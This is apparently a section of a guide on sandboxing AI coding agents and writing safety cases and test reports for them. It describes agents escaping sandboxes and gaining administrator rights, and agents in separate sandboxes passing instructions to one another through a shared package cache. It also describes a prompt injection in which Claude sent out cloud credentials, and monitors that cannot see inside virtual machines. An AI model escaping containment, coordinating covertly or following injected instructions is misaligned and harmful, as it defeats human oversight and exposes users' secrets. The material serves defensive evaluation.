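Holloran (2026) argues in *Sandboxing Coding Agents* that file and network isolation will contain a coding agent if secrets stay out of the sandbox, but that approval prompts and lists of permitted commands won't. Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, argued for microVMs in a talk on 1 July 2026. According to The Stack, Bhardwaj said that an agent that took over the kernel inside a microVM would still not control the host, which made escape substantially harder but not impossible. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly treats hardware-backed virtualisation as a stronger barrier between customers than containers in its cloud guidance.

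On the other side, Dinaburg's escapes from a virtual machine led Schneier to tell readers that containing an agent this way won't work. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, tries to weigh the arguments. Green recounts that OpenAI rebuilt its package proxy in July without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on a research cluster.

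Green also raises a problem that stronger sandboxes wouldn't solve, because it can arise without any agent escaping. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green notes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. If the agents were personal assistants and the cache were email or WhatsApp, this would supply the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next.

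Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the sandbox. Bhardwaj was describing the wall around the code, while OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through the package proxy, a permitted opening in that wall. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents never needed the proxy, because they could have asked a person or another agent outside to put packages in a read-only folder. He added that high-security tests normally put a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, around the sandbox. That would suit an evaluation, but it would make an assistant much less useful by preventing it from sending email. The wall matters too, since OpenAI found escapes from its own hardened virtual machines in October.

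The evidence for relying only on influencing what an agent tries to do is worse than the evidence for containing it. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes that had something useful outside them. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut this by up to 96 per cent. Even if the best reduction applied to every model, they would still reach outside in about one case in a hundred, though these scenarios were unusually tempting.

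Human approval doesn't make up for weak isolation. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 per cent of the permission prompts in Claude Code. In an internal exercise, one of its researchers tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, and Claude sent out the cloud credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic concluded that only file and network restrictions could have stopped this, because the instruction came from the user.

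Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine, and for now administrators have to collect the logs afterwards. A case that relies on both a sealed sandbox and live monitoring must include evidence that the two work together. OpenAI says its plan after the Hugging Face incident consists of containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

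For the invoice plugin, a hardened sandbox can probably support nearly the whole case. The plugin has fixed code and needs five narrow calls, and its author is unlikely to use a valuable hypervisor flaw to get a small firm's invoices. For a capable agent with a command line and many permitted services, the case should assume that an escape will happen at some point. It should then show that somebody would notice and could stop the agent quickly, and that the agent couldn't reach much in the meantime.

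### What to put in the test report

The test report gives the reader of the case what they need to check it. For Ana's firm, it might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claims | Claims A to F with all five fields, and for each one "passed", "failed" or "indeterminate" |
| Exclusions | Processor timing; whatever the billing service does with Ana's data afterwards |
| Versions | Plugin 2.3, host 5.1, the kernel, the microVM software, the model and its instructions, with the hash of the configuration record |
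| Attacker and budget | Two named models with the host's source code, 150 serious runs each and the token limit per run; one outside tester for five days |
| Coverage | All 45 cells of the matrix; 11 of the 13 programs on the graph, with the names of the two nobody tested |
| Controls | Every positive control worked; the suite detected 17 of 20 seeded faults, and 19 of 20 new ones after repairs |
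| Failures | The converter put Ben's customer list in Ana's PDF; the firm now runs one converter per user, and the repeated test passed |
| Expiry | 1 March, or earlier if the configuration changes, someone publishes a relevant flaw or a much more capable model becomes available |

With no escapes in 150 runs, the upper limit on the escape rate for each model is about 2 per cent. The report should give that figure alongside the budget, and state how many runs the engineers discarded as indeterminate and why. Readers need this to judge whether the 150 runs were serious attempts or were selected from a much larger number.

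The case should include failures that have since been repaired, though firms are often tempted to leave them out. A repaired failure shows that the tests can detect a real leak, and it suggests where to look for similar ones. For example, if the converter used its own access on behalf of whoever wrote the file, the backup program might do the same when it restores a file. Because a list of untested programs could help attackers, a firm can give the full report to customers in confidence and publish only the claims, the exclusions and the expiry date.
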